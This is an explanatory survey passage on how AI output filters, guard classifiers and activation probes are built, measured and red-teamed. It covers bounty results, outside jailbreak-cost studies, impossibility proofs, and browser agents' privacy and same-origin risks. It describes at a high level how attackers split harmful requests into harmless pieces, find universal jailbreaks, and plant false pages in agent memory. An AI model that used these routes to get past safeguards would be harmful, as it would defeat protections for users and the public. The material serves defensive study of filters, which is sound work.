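Lenin and colleagues found that an early version of HaloGuard 2.0 was largely classifying the user's request and ignoring the reply. Only 2.2% of the 144,721 harmful replies in its training data contained any harmless text before the harm began, so a classifier could score well by deciding from the request alone.

A test with 332 pairs of replies checked whether the guard was reacting to the reply or to the request. Both replies in a pair answered the same request, but one stayed safe and the other turned harmful partway through. The early version of the guard flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9% of pairs, both replies in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe reply. A guard that judged replies badly would have made that mistake in at least a few pairs, so this one seems to have reacted to the request, which both replies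 shared. When it flagged a harmful reply, it typically did so 40 tokens before the harm began.

Despite this, the early version scored 91.6 on HarmBench, a widely used test set, while the best of the established guards in the comparison scored 88.2. Improvement on the pairs also barely changed the usual scores. One round of corrective training raised the share of pairs the guard handled correctly to 88%, but its average F1 rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues suspect that part of the improvement was not real, because different models had written the safe and harmful replies and the guard may have learned to recognise their styles. In the final training data, the same model wrote both.

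A guard with this flaw adds little to an input check. It will flag a refusal because the request was harmful, and it will miss a harmful answer to an innocent question, though catching such answers is one of the main reasons to check output. Deployers can run a similar test by writing a safe and a harmful answer to each of a few dozen requests and checking whether the filter separates them.

The correction in HaloGuard 2.0 is only partial. The released guard averages the weights of the early and corrected versions because the average scores better on the test sets. In an earlier round, the averaged guard detected 47.6% of harm that began partway through a reply, while the corrected version alone detected 72.6%. But the corrected version's F1 was almost five points lower, so a deployer choosing by F1 would have picked the averaged guard, which was worse at catching a reply as it turned harmful.

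SentGuard's early detection raises the same suspicion, because a guard that flagged every answer to a harmful request would also catch nearly all harmful replies within two sentences. Its results on WildGuardTest ease that suspicion. Most replies there are safe answers to harmful-sounding requests, and SentGuard wrongly flagged only 4.5% of the safe replies.

### Harmless replies, specialist subjects and other languages

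Some over-blocking comes from single words. Lenin and colleagues found that their early guard reacted to "coke" meaning the drink and "shoot" meaning to take photographs. More training examples can fix these errors. Requests from a nurse who asks about overdose thresholds, or an engineer who needs to understand an attack to prevent it, are harder to handle because a harmful reply may use nearly the same words as a legitimate one.

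Measured over-blocking rates vary widely by test. HaloGuard 2.0 wrongly flags 5.4% of the harmless replies in the XSTest test set but 27% of those in Aegis 2.0. A more capable general model doesn't necessarily over-block less. Yu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a guard without special training, and it flagged 24.6% of the safe replies in BeaverTails, another common test set, at some point. The far smaller SentGuard flagged 7.9%.

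Checking a reply repeatedly as it streams makes over-blocking worse. A guard that wrongly flags 0.1% of sentences would wrongly stop about 1.6% of 16-sentence replies if its errors were independent. Errors within the same reply are usually related, so the increase may be smaller. Still, a threshold that works for finished replies can be too low for streaming.

Simply training a classifier to be more lenient can also make it miss more harmful replies. Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline replies as safe without adding harmful replies on the same subjects. The false-positive rate halved, but detection fell by 17 percentage points, apparently because the classifier had learned that whole subjects were safe.

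Specialist subjects cause the opposite problem, because harmful advice can contain no alarming words. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk, so someone who asks how to hide large haircuts may be planning to mislead investors. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of 2,275 examples from finance, medicine and law. At classifying replies, OpenAI's moderation service scored an F1 of 0.6 out of 100. WildGuard, an open guard, scored 77.4, and the specialised guard that Choi and colleagues trained scored 92.7.

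The near-zero score partly reflects a difference in policy. Choi and colleagues count unqualified professional advice and misinformation as harmful, and OpenAI's service has no category for either. Some of their labels are also debatable. For example, they label an explanation of arbitrage betting (placing bets at different bookmakers to guarantee a profit) as harmful, though they acknowledge that it isn't always illegal. Co-authors with banking experience checked the finance labels, but no professionals checked the others. They also trained their guard on data made in much the same way as the test data. The ranking is therefore uncertain, but a bank or clinic that relies on a general filter shouldn't expect it to flag bad professional advice.

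Error rates also vary by language. Lenin and colleagues tested a multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 on the same conversations in 17 languages. In English, it missed 4.6% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 4.7% of harmless ones. It missed 22.2% and wrongly flagged 12.8% in Hindi, and 12.0% and 10.0% in Thai. Changing the threshold can't solve this, because it would reduce one error by increasing the other. A deployer with many Hindi-speaking users needs a better classifier for Hindi or more human review.

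### What happens after a flag

If only 8.7% of flags are right, the action has to do little harm when a flag is wrong. Replacing the reply with a refusal or a safer answer would mildly annoy about 1,000 wrongly flagged users per million exchanges. Adding a crisis line's number would do even less harm. Suspending all 1,095 accounts would mostly punish people who had done nothing wrong, and reporting them to the police would be much worse.

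More serious actions therefore need more evidence. Suppose a second check keeps 95% of the correct flags and clears 95% of the false ones. If its errors are independent of the first filter's, about 140 flags remain, of which 90, or 64%, are correct. People can do this second check, but at three minutes per flag, reviewing the original 1,095 would take about 55 hours. Several flags on one account are also stronger evidence than one, although someone writing a crime novel could trigger dozens of false flags.

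Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. They also allege that an image he sent in his final conversation scored zero for self-harm. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

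These are claims by the two sides of a lawsuit, not findings by a court. If the parents' numbers are correct, though, a more accurate text classifier would have made little difference, because the system had already produced hundreds of flags about one person and had no rule for acting on them.

Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI had banned the attacker's account. The company says automated tools and human investigators identified the account in June 2025, about eight months before the attack. Its threshold for contacting the police was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that some employees had wanted to alert the police.

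OpenAI later said that it had changed its criteria and would have referred the account under the new ones, and that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban. The flag and the human review worked, according to OpenAI, but the ban was easy to get around, and the company took no further action after deciding not to call the police. This doesn't show that calling the police would have prevented the shooting.

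In November 2026, OpenAI announced stricter rules on violence. According to the Polish technology site CHIP, which cites Reuters, ChatGPT will no longer give details of the weapons used in mass attacks or how to obtain them, though it will still help users understand the background to such attacks and recognise warning signs. If a user keeps returning to violence or seems fixated on hurting people, ChatGPT will respond more cautiously and may end the conversation. Repeated cases can lead to a temporary suspension, and OpenAI plans to tell the parents if the suspended user is a minor.

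The Indian Express reports that OpenAI also changed how it responds to people who try to generate sexual material involving children. It suspends their accounts for 24 hours and shows them a warning that directs them to specialised support. It permanently bans accounts that repeatedly break these rules. The suspension is a mild penalty for such a serious attempt, but the company can reverse it when the classifier is wrong.

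Notices to parents depend on knowing who is a minor. OpenAI estimates age with another classifier, based on how people write and what they discuss, and this classifier also makes errors. It may place an adult under a teenager's restrictions, or mistake a teenager for an adult, in which case the parents get no notice. CHIP also mentions a report by Common Sense Media, a US group that reviews media for families. The report found that in worrying conversations about self-harm, depression or eating disorders, the teenage version of ChatGPT often notified parents late or not at all. Faster notices would help in many of those cases, but they could endanger a teenager writing about violence at home.

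OpenAI has announced the November rules, but their effect is still unknown. The company plans to publish its first Community Safeguards Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. To be useful, the report would have to include how many suspensions OpenAI reversed as well as how many it imposed.

### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs, drug use and thoughts of suicide. If they expect company staff or the police to read these conversations, some will stop asking, including people who need help. False positives strengthen the objection. In the example with a million exchanges, reviewers would read about 1,000 harmless ones to find 95 harmful ones.

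One reply is that the system has to process the text anyway to answer it. If the software uses an automatic score once and then discards it, nobody learns anything new. OpenAI has also limited what it passes on. In August 2025 it said that it might refer imminent threats against others to the police after human review, but that it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy.

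This is a good defence of a filter that blocks a reply, but a weaker defence of a system that keeps records. OpenAI suggests that deployers use the scores for logs and audit trails as well as for human review. Anyone who obtained these logs could see which users had written about sex or self-harm. But if deployers deleted all records immediately, they could not notice a pattern like the one the Raines allege or investigate a wrongful suspension.

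Deployers can reduce the conflict by setting a higher threshold for human review than for changing a reply, and by deleting scores after a fixed period. They can also run the filter on their own machines instead of sending conversations to another company for checking. GLiGuard, with 0.3 billion weights, and HaloGuard 2.0, with 0.8 billion, are small enough for many companies to do this. The deployer's staff could still read any stored conversations, so the deployer would need rules about who may open a flagged one and why.

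## How well do output filters hold against people who try to defeat them?

A company has to let skilled people attack a filter to find out how well it holds against adaptive attackers. Anthropic has published the most detailed results, from tests of several generations of a filter that guards its Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Outside testers have also reported results. So far, the best defences have increased the time an expert attacker needs from minutes to hours, but no filter has been shown to keep determined experts out.

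### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the original version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Its "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules for what the filter should allow and block. In their example on chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training wrote requests to match the rules, along with harmful and harmless replies. The researchers then expanded this training data by translating and rephrasing the examples and adding known jailbreaks. If a new danger appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new training data.

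They trained two classifiers on this material. One checked the user's input, and the other scored the reply after every token and could stop it partway.

For the main test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to extract answers to ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One apparent success came from a bug in the surrounding software, which could send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

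The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be a usable product. Sharma and colleagues built a milder version for deployment, which raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. They tested this version with automated attacks, and Anthropic reports that it cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The 3,000 hours of human effort are therefore not evidence that the milder version is robust. Anthropic also reports that participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

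### Reading both sides of the conversation

Further testing showed that judging a reply without the conversation that produced it left gaps in the defense. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore tried an exchange classifier, which reads the request and the reply together. It scores the user's message first, then rescores the exchange after each new batch of tokens the model generates. It keeps its earlier computation in memory so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text each time.

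An exchange classifier could judge mainly the request, as the early version of HaloGuard 2.0 did. Cunningham and colleagues used their input classifier as an exchange classifier without specially training it for that task. This matters less for weapons, where blocking the request is also a success.

Paid participants attacked both designs, trying to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets adequate answers to at least six. Other language models grade each answer against a checklist, and an answer is adequate if it earns at least half the points that an unguarded model's answer earns.

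Participants found 13 such attacks against a rebuilt version of the older pair of classifiers in 695,000 attempts. Four of these worked on all eight questions, and the participants who found them estimated spending an average of 27 hours on each. Participants found two attacks against the exchange classifier in 226,000 attempts. One worked on all eight questions, and the participant who found it reported spending 100 hours on it.

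The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the older pair because a larger model had to read the replies. To save money, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade, in which a cheap classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The cheap classifier's threshold can be low without annoying users, because its flags only trigger a second check.

The cascade's first classifier uses about a third as much compute as the accurate one and passes about 10% of traffic on to it. If the accurate classifier uses one unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses 1/3 + 0.1, or about 0.43 units. The cascade used less than a fifth as much compute as the old single exchange classifier. Much of that saving came from newer models and better software, since the new accurate classifier on its own would have used only a third as much compute as the old one.

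The drawback of a cascade is that the accurate classifier cannot catch attacks missed by the first classifier, which uses less compute. Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal data, but an attack unlike any of those may still go unflagged.

### A probe inside the model

The lightweight classifier still accounted for about 77% of the cascade's compute, because it had to process everything. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that uses numbers the guarded model has already computed.

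As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations. For each token t, the probe calculates:

p_t = σ(W · ψ_t + b)

ψ_t is the list of activations from all the layers, W is an equally long list of weights, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and adds b. This gives a raw score, z_t, which the function σ converts into a probability of harm. A raw score of 0 corresponds to 50%, 3 to about 95% and −3 to about 5%. Training only has to find W and b.

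The model already computes the activations to write its reply, so a probe adds only its own multiplications and additions. For one of Google's open models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier with four billion weights would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

Single tokens can produce freak scores, and in streaming moderation one flag is enough to stop a reply. During training, the probe therefore averages the raw scores of the latest 16 tokens:

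z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

If one token scores 8 after fifteen that scored −4, harm would look almost certain from the last score alone, but the average of all sixteen is −3.25, which corresponds to a probability of harm of about 4%. In deployment, the probe uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

Labels that apply to whole exchanges also complicate training. If two exchanges open identically and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards 50% on the shared opening, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Lenin and colleagues dealt with this by marking where the harm begins. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token in proportion to e^(z̄_t), where z̄_t is the averaged score, so a token with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with −3. This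 weighting barely penalises the probe for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful exchange, but heavily penalises a confident false alarm in a harmless one.

On about 7,000 exchanges recorded during earlier red-teaming, attacks succeeded against the finished probe about 1.4% of the time. That was better than the cascade's low-compute classifier and nearly as good as its accurate one. The probe did worse without the averaging, without the weighting or with activations from fewer layers. But nobody had adapted these attacks to the probe. In a November 2026 case study, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, warns that the choice of attacks can make evaluations of AI monitors misleading. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, which could inconvenience chemistry teachers and students.

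The probe turned out to be more useful in combination. Its scores on the recorded attacks agreed less with those of a separate classifier than two separate classifiers agreed with each other, so each could make up for some of the other's mistakes. In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. For those, the system calculates:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

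Both inputs are raw scores, not probabilities. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is −0.15, so the classifier's low score has cancelled most of the probe's high one. Because the probe uses almost no compute, the whole system uses about 0.055 units per exchange on the scale above, an eighth of the cascade's 0.43. Cunningham and colleagues report the same saving. Anthropic estimates that the filter would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

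Most deployers can't copy this design, because a company that uses Claude or ChatGPT through an API doesn't receive the activations and has to rely on whatever the developer has built. But a company that runs a model on its own machines can train a probe for that model.

### One success in 198,000 attempts

The table gives the results for all four systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared. We added the 95% intervals, assuming that successes follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events.

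| System | Model it guarded | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand attempts (95% interval) | Filter's computing cost (older pair = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 in 695,000 | 0.019 (0.010 to 0.032) | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 (0.001 to 0.032) | 150 | 0.038% |
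| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 (0.003 to 0.021) | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 (0.0001 to 0.028) | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system has the lowest measured rate, but a single high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is weak evidence that it is stronger than the older pair. The interval for its rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts, which includes the older pair's rate of 0.019. A system exactly as weak as the older pair would yield 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time.

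The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the attempts weren't all independent. Participants made the 198,000 attempts in about 1,736 hours, or 114 an hour, so many of them must have been automated or small variations on one idea.

Together, the three newer systems had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the two older ones. This is better evidence that reading the whole exchange helps, although the conditions also changed between campaigns. The guarded models differed, and for the last two systems Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions and paid more for attacks that worked on all eight. They also gave participants sample questions with the grading checklists, which probably made the attackers more effective and the newer systems look weaker than they were.

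Participants found a universal jailbreak for the final system, if the term means an attack that works on a majority of the questions in a domain. Cunningham and colleagues give this definition, which is close to the usual one, and the one high-risk vulnerability worked on at least six of the eight questions. Anthropic's description of the system as having "no universal jailbreak yet discovered" is true if a universal jailbreak has to work on all eight.

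In the bounty programme, no attack on the cascade answered all eight questions. However, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, whose authors all work at Anthropic, reports in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The abstract of the conference version presents the cascade as the production system and claims that no attack succeeded on all eight questions, without mentioning the outside experts. The authors deserve credit for publishing the footnote, but it shows how much a result can depend on who attacks and with what tools.

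Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues measured to 0.05%. But the rebuilt version of the older pair refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and compared with that rate the drop is about a third. Both intermediate systems also refused less than the final one. The final rate is still low, at 500 refusals per million requests, though many of those are probably mistaken, since weapons requests are rare.

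### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers systems released up to October 2025, offers broader evidence than any one developer can. The institute's experts work with the leading companies and pose as attackers, and they found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested.

In tests of biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in one system. Another system, released six months later, required a new attack that took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. The institute doesn't name the two systems, but it attributes the general progress to extra layers of protection, including Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's safety training, and to faster repair of known jailbreaks.

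More capable models were not necessarily more resistant to attack. Among the models in a public attack competition, scores on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

Comparing harmful subjects within a single model comes closer to isolating the effect of a filter. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and much less time for other harmful subjects. Developers often build extra classifiers for only one kind of misuse, so these classifiers may explain most of the difference. However, the institute points out that subjects with few legitimate uses are also easier to defend, because a developer can block more without harming ordinary users.

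The UK AI Security Institute tested the biological safeguards of OpenAI and Anthropic, found dozens of weaknesses, including new universal jailbreaks, and helped fix critical ones. In February 2026, it announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The hours an expert needs to break a safeguard may therefore become a poor measure of security, because a program running unattended could carry out an attack that once took an expert a day.

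FAR.AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, instead measures security by the cost of a successful attack. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its researchers broke known jailbreaks into basic components and built a toolkit that automatically recombines them. They sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models and estimated how much an attacker using the toolkit would have to spend to find an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

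Finding a universal jailbreak, an attack that worked in every domain tested, cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding a jailbreak for cyberattacks alone cost $24 for Grok 4.5. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with their toolkit would cost more than $14,000.

These are the most recent independent figures, published in July 2026, but they cover complete systems and don't isolate the filters' contribution. The estimates also assume an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, an expert attacker could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. So $14,000 is the price of finding an attack with one particular toolkit, and a more skilled attacker might pay much less.

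### Two arguments that filters can't be complete

Some researchers argue that no improvement in classifiers can solve the problem. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, start from the observation that a harmful whole can have harmless parts. Let P be the set of texts that a filter permits. A forbidden text w may be a combination of pieces e₁ to eₙ, arranged according to some structure S:

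w = S(e₁, …, eₙ), where every eᵢ is in P but w is not

A user can split a request for harmful text into harmless pieces, and the filter correctly lets each one through. If the user requests the pieces in separate conversations, the filter never has the whole text to check. For example, a burglar might ask about a museum's opening hours in one conversation and its floor plan in another, and a tourist could ask for either.

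The argument is hard to fault, but it assumes an attacker who knows which pieces to ask for and how to combine them. In the extreme case, an attacker could assemble any forbidden text from permitted letters, but only by already knowing the text. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their argument therefore raises more concern about attackers with some expertise than about novices, though a novice might also learn from a model how the pieces fit together.

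Glukhov and colleagues also prove that a filter that reads only the output would have to block everything to guarantee that no harmful meaning gets through. Such a filter can't always determine what a text means to a reader who has information the filter lacks. The result assumes that the model perfectly follows any instruction about its output, and they accept that the proof doesn't cover filters that also read the input. An exchange classifier reads both, but it is still vulnerable to harmful requests split into pieces across conversations, because it reads one conversation at a time.

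Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, address filters weaker than the model they guard. Most real filters are weaker, since one as large as the model would be expensive. Ball and colleagues add that if a filter were as capable as the model, it would be unclear why anyone should keep using the untrusted model, or how to make sure the filter itself was safe.

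Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic method of sealing a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computation. The best-known version asks for

r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two large primes. Someone who knows the primes can find the answer quickly. Anyone else, as far as cryptographers know, has to square a number t times in a row, and extra computers don't help because each step needs the result of the one before.

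Ball and colleagues construct a model that can solve such puzzles and follow any instructions inside. They show how to generate prompts that hide a harmful instruction in a puzzle, and that no filter running much faster than the model can tell apart from innocent prompts. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) state the same condition, that the filter must use substantially less computation than the model.

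This proves that some models exist for which no low-compute input filter works. It doesn't prove that Claude or ChatGPT is such a model, because Ball and colleagues designed theirs to open puzzles and admit that it is contrived. They reply that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before. In 2016, thieves used a flaw that had seemed theoretical to steal more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. That is a good reason not to dismiss the proof, but it doesn't make this weakness likely.

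Their result on output filters is stronger in one respect, because it holds even for filters that use more computation than the model. For any harmless model, they construct a second model that produces some harmful outputs, yet no efficient filter can tell its outputs from the first model's. This requires them to construct the standard of harm as well, under which an output is harmful if it hides a sealed message that neither the model nor the filter could open in a practical amount of time.

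The proof has little bearing on instructions for a weapon, which a person has to be able to read and use. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. The proof is more relevant to their other example, a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering the company away from certain kinds of customer. People may not recognise the harm in such a plan until the company has carried it out.

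Both proofs about filters by Ball and colleagues assume that the filter has no access to the model's internals, and Glukhov and colleagues likewise leave out methods that use internal activations. Anthropic's probe falls outside these assumptions, so the proofs don't rule out that a probe could succeed where a separate filter can't. But they don't show that it will, and participants found one way past a system that had a probe. Deployers most need to know how often a given filter will fail, and none of the arguments predicts that.

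### What a higher price buys

A filter that experts can beat in seven hours will still stop people who give up after ten minutes. The UK AI Security Institute expects a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. This protection is limited, because an organised group could easily spare seven hours. The GAO investigators spent up to twelve hours with each chatbot.

An attacker who needs hundreds of attempts also leaves hundreds of flagged exchanges, so the developer can notice them and close the account before an attempt succeeds. Glukhov and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring, together with limits on what untrusted users may do, because they see filtering as a security problem that better classifiers alone won't solve. Monitoring is also the best available answer to their own argument that attackers can assemble a harmful answer from harmless pieces,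 if the developer compares conversations from the same account. An attacker can respond by using several accounts, and comparing conversations strengthens the privacy objection to monitoring.

An attack that gets past a filter may still make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions under two attacks of the kind that had worked against older filters. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and to 32.3% under the other, while guessing would score about 25%. A novice who can't check the chemistry would be taking a serious risk by relying on such answers. But the two attacks lowered accuracy by very different amounts, which suggests that others might lower it less.

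Attackers can share and reuse a universal jailbreak, so if one person spends $14,000 to find it and gives it to a thousand others, the cost is about $14 per person. The harm depends on how quickly the developer learns of the jailbreak and repairs the system, so a developer needs a way for outsiders to report jailbreaks as well as a good filter.

Attackers can also switch to a model with weaker defenses. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can get it from Grok 4.5 for $58, so they have little reason to spend $14,000 on a better-defended model. A strong filter still keeps a deployer's own product from providing that help, but it reduces total harm much less while poorly defended models are available.

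Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are the most difficult case. A user who runs one at home can leave out the filter and cheaply remove the model's trained refusals. The developer can't fix a copy after someone has downloaded it. Early research suggests that developers could remove some dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. However, the UK AI Security Institute considers it unclear how well this works in practice.

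The institute cites estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months. If that holds for dangerous capabilities too, a perfect filter on a closed model would keep a new capability out of general reach for less than a year. The institute argues that the delay is still valuable because it gives governments and companies time to prepare. For instance, they could tighten screening of synthetic DNA orders before an unfiltered model has the same capability.

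## What changes when a system can use the internet?

A model's training data ends at some date, so a travel assistant without web access can't find out whether the Hotel Aurora has a room free in March or whether a strike has closed the airport. With web access, the assistant can provide current facts and sources that the user can check, and it can complete tasks online, such as booking the room. A deployer can supply some of this in other ways, such as by connecting the assistant to its own booking database, but no company's databases cover everything its customers might ask about.

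### What browsing adds

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an early experiment in which OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only browser. The model could search with Bing, follow links, scroll, find words on a page and quote passages. It then wrote an answer from the quoted passages and cited them.

Human judges preferred the best version's answers to the highest-voted answers on a Reddit forum 69% of the time, and to answers from people using the same browser 56% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a test whose questions invite common misconceptions, 75% of the model's answers were true, and it outperformed GPT-3, which had no browser.

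Browsing accounts for only part of WebGPT's success. Nakano and colleagues also trained a scoring model on human preferences, had WebGPT write 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. The results are also about five years old, and current models can answer far more questions without the web. But a model's training can't cover later events, so browsing still helps with prices, opening hours and news.

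References make an answer easier to check, because judging whether a source supports a claim is simpler than researching the claim from scratch. This only helps if someone opens the source. For example, Air Canada's chatbot linked to the policy that contradicted its answer about refunds.

### Three flows

A system with web access can take in content written by strangers, send data out, and act on other people's computers. The extent of each depends on the type of access.

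| Type of access | Content coming in | Data going out | Actions on other people's systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search in a stored index | Copies of pages, possibly out of date | Search terms reach whoever runs the index, but not the sites | None |
| Fetching live pages | Current pages | Search terms reach the search provider, and requested addresses reach the sites | Few, though opening some links changes something on the site |
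| Browser agent | Current pages, including private ones in the user's accounts | Addresses, and anything the agent types, uploads or sends | Almost anything the user could do there |

A stored index of web pages is safer than live browsing mainly because it limits what the system can send and do, but its pages still come from the same unknown authors as live ones. *Navigating the Risks* (2024), a survey of threats to AI agents, concludes that WebGPT faced more severe risks from bad input than a model without web access, because nothing cleaned the web pages before the model processed them.

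Fetching a live page can also have side effects. Opening a link should only retrieve a page, but on a badly designed site it can log someone out or delete a file. OpenAI acknowledged in 2021 that WebGPT's searches and clicks could have side effects.

A browser agent also sends data to the company that runs the model. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, distinguishes four zones: the chat, the servers that run the model, each website the user visits, and the wider internet. If a user asks an agent to summarise her medical records, the text is usually sent from her computer to the model's servers, even if the agent never opens another site.

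### False and one-sided pages

A model with browsing can give a false answer to a question that a model without it declines to answer. One TruthfulQA question is whether a wish made in a dream will come true. GPT-3's answer was that it had no comment, while WebGPT's was that people can make a wish come true by the power of thought. Nakano and colleagues chose this example to illustrate a failure, and WebGPT was more truthful than GPT-3 overall. But they also warned that WebGPT's references made it seem more authoritative, so users might rely on it too much.

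The references a system cites can be one-sided. WebGPT's training rewarded sources that human judges would find convincing, even if they didn't reflect the evidence fairly, and the model usually accepted the assumptions in a question. If a user asked a similar assistant why the Hotel Aurora is so noisy, it might cite three complaints about noise and leave out forty reviews from guests who found it quiet.

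Some pages are deliberately misleading. Companies have long written pages to rank well in search engines, and they have the same reason to write pages that AI assistants will repeat. A hotel's false praise of itself may be enough to mislead an assistant, even without a hidden instruction. Page design can also influence an agent that clicks. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) cites research that found browser agents vulnerable to "dark patterns", designs that push visitors towards choices they wouldn't otherwise make.

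False content can also affect an agent's answers long after the visit, because several browser agents use earlier chats when they answer new questions. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe a user who visits a fake version of her bank's website. The agent may recognise the fraud at the time but still give her the fake site's phone number when she asks for the bank's number weeks later. They didn't carry out this attack, but they found that Perplexity's Comet browser could list animals that a fictional Alice liked by combining several pages they had visited earlier. Nothing obvious would have stopped it from including a false one.

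### What searches and clicks give away

When a system searches the internet, someone outside the conversation learns what the user wants to know. If an employee asks an assistant to compare three companies as takeover targets, the search provider may receive the companies' names, and the assistant may visit each company's website. The deployer can sign a contract with the search provider about what happens to the data, but not with every site.

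A model may also disclose more in a search than a person would. A customer recovering from chemotherapy would probably search for "quiet hotel Lisbon". If she has mentioned her illness to the model, it might add that to the search to get better results.

An agent can reveal a secret through its clicks, even if it never types the secret. *AgentTell* (2026) is a set of 100 test tasks in which an agent learns a secret on one website and then completes a task on another. The second site offers some actions that would reveal the secret and a more general option that wouldn't. For example, an agent might read in a customer's email that she has an appointment at a fertility clinic. On a hotel site, it could then select a filter for rooms near that clinic, or search the whole district and compare the distances itself. The filter is quicker, but using it reveals the clinic to the hotel site.

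The agent can carry information between sites because it keeps a record of its work. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) says this record contains the user's instructions, what the agent observed and how it responded at each step. Deleting the record after every page would prevent some leaks, but the agent would struggle to compare two hotels listed on different pages.

A deployer has to run an agent on realistic tasks to find out how much it discloses. *AgentTell* cites a 2025 study by Zharmagambetov and colleagues, which found that a model can look more protective of privacy when asked whether a disclosure is appropriate than it is when acting as an agent.

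### What seven browsers let their agents do

Browsers normally enforce the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading or changing another's content. A user can therefore have her bank and an untrustworthy shop open at once without the shop reading her balance. A browser agent can weaken this separation if it reads both pages and can type into either.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington built test websites and used them to test the agents in seven browsers in January and February 2026. They tested OpenAI's Atlas with and without its Agent Mode, in which the agent operates the browser. In one test, a page embedded content from another site, as many sites do with advertisements.

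| Agent | Reads content embedded from another site | Reads other sites' tabs | Reads hidden password text | Types into a page when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | No | After switching to Agent Mode |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes, if logged in | Yes |
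| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | Yes, in Auto Browse mode |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords |

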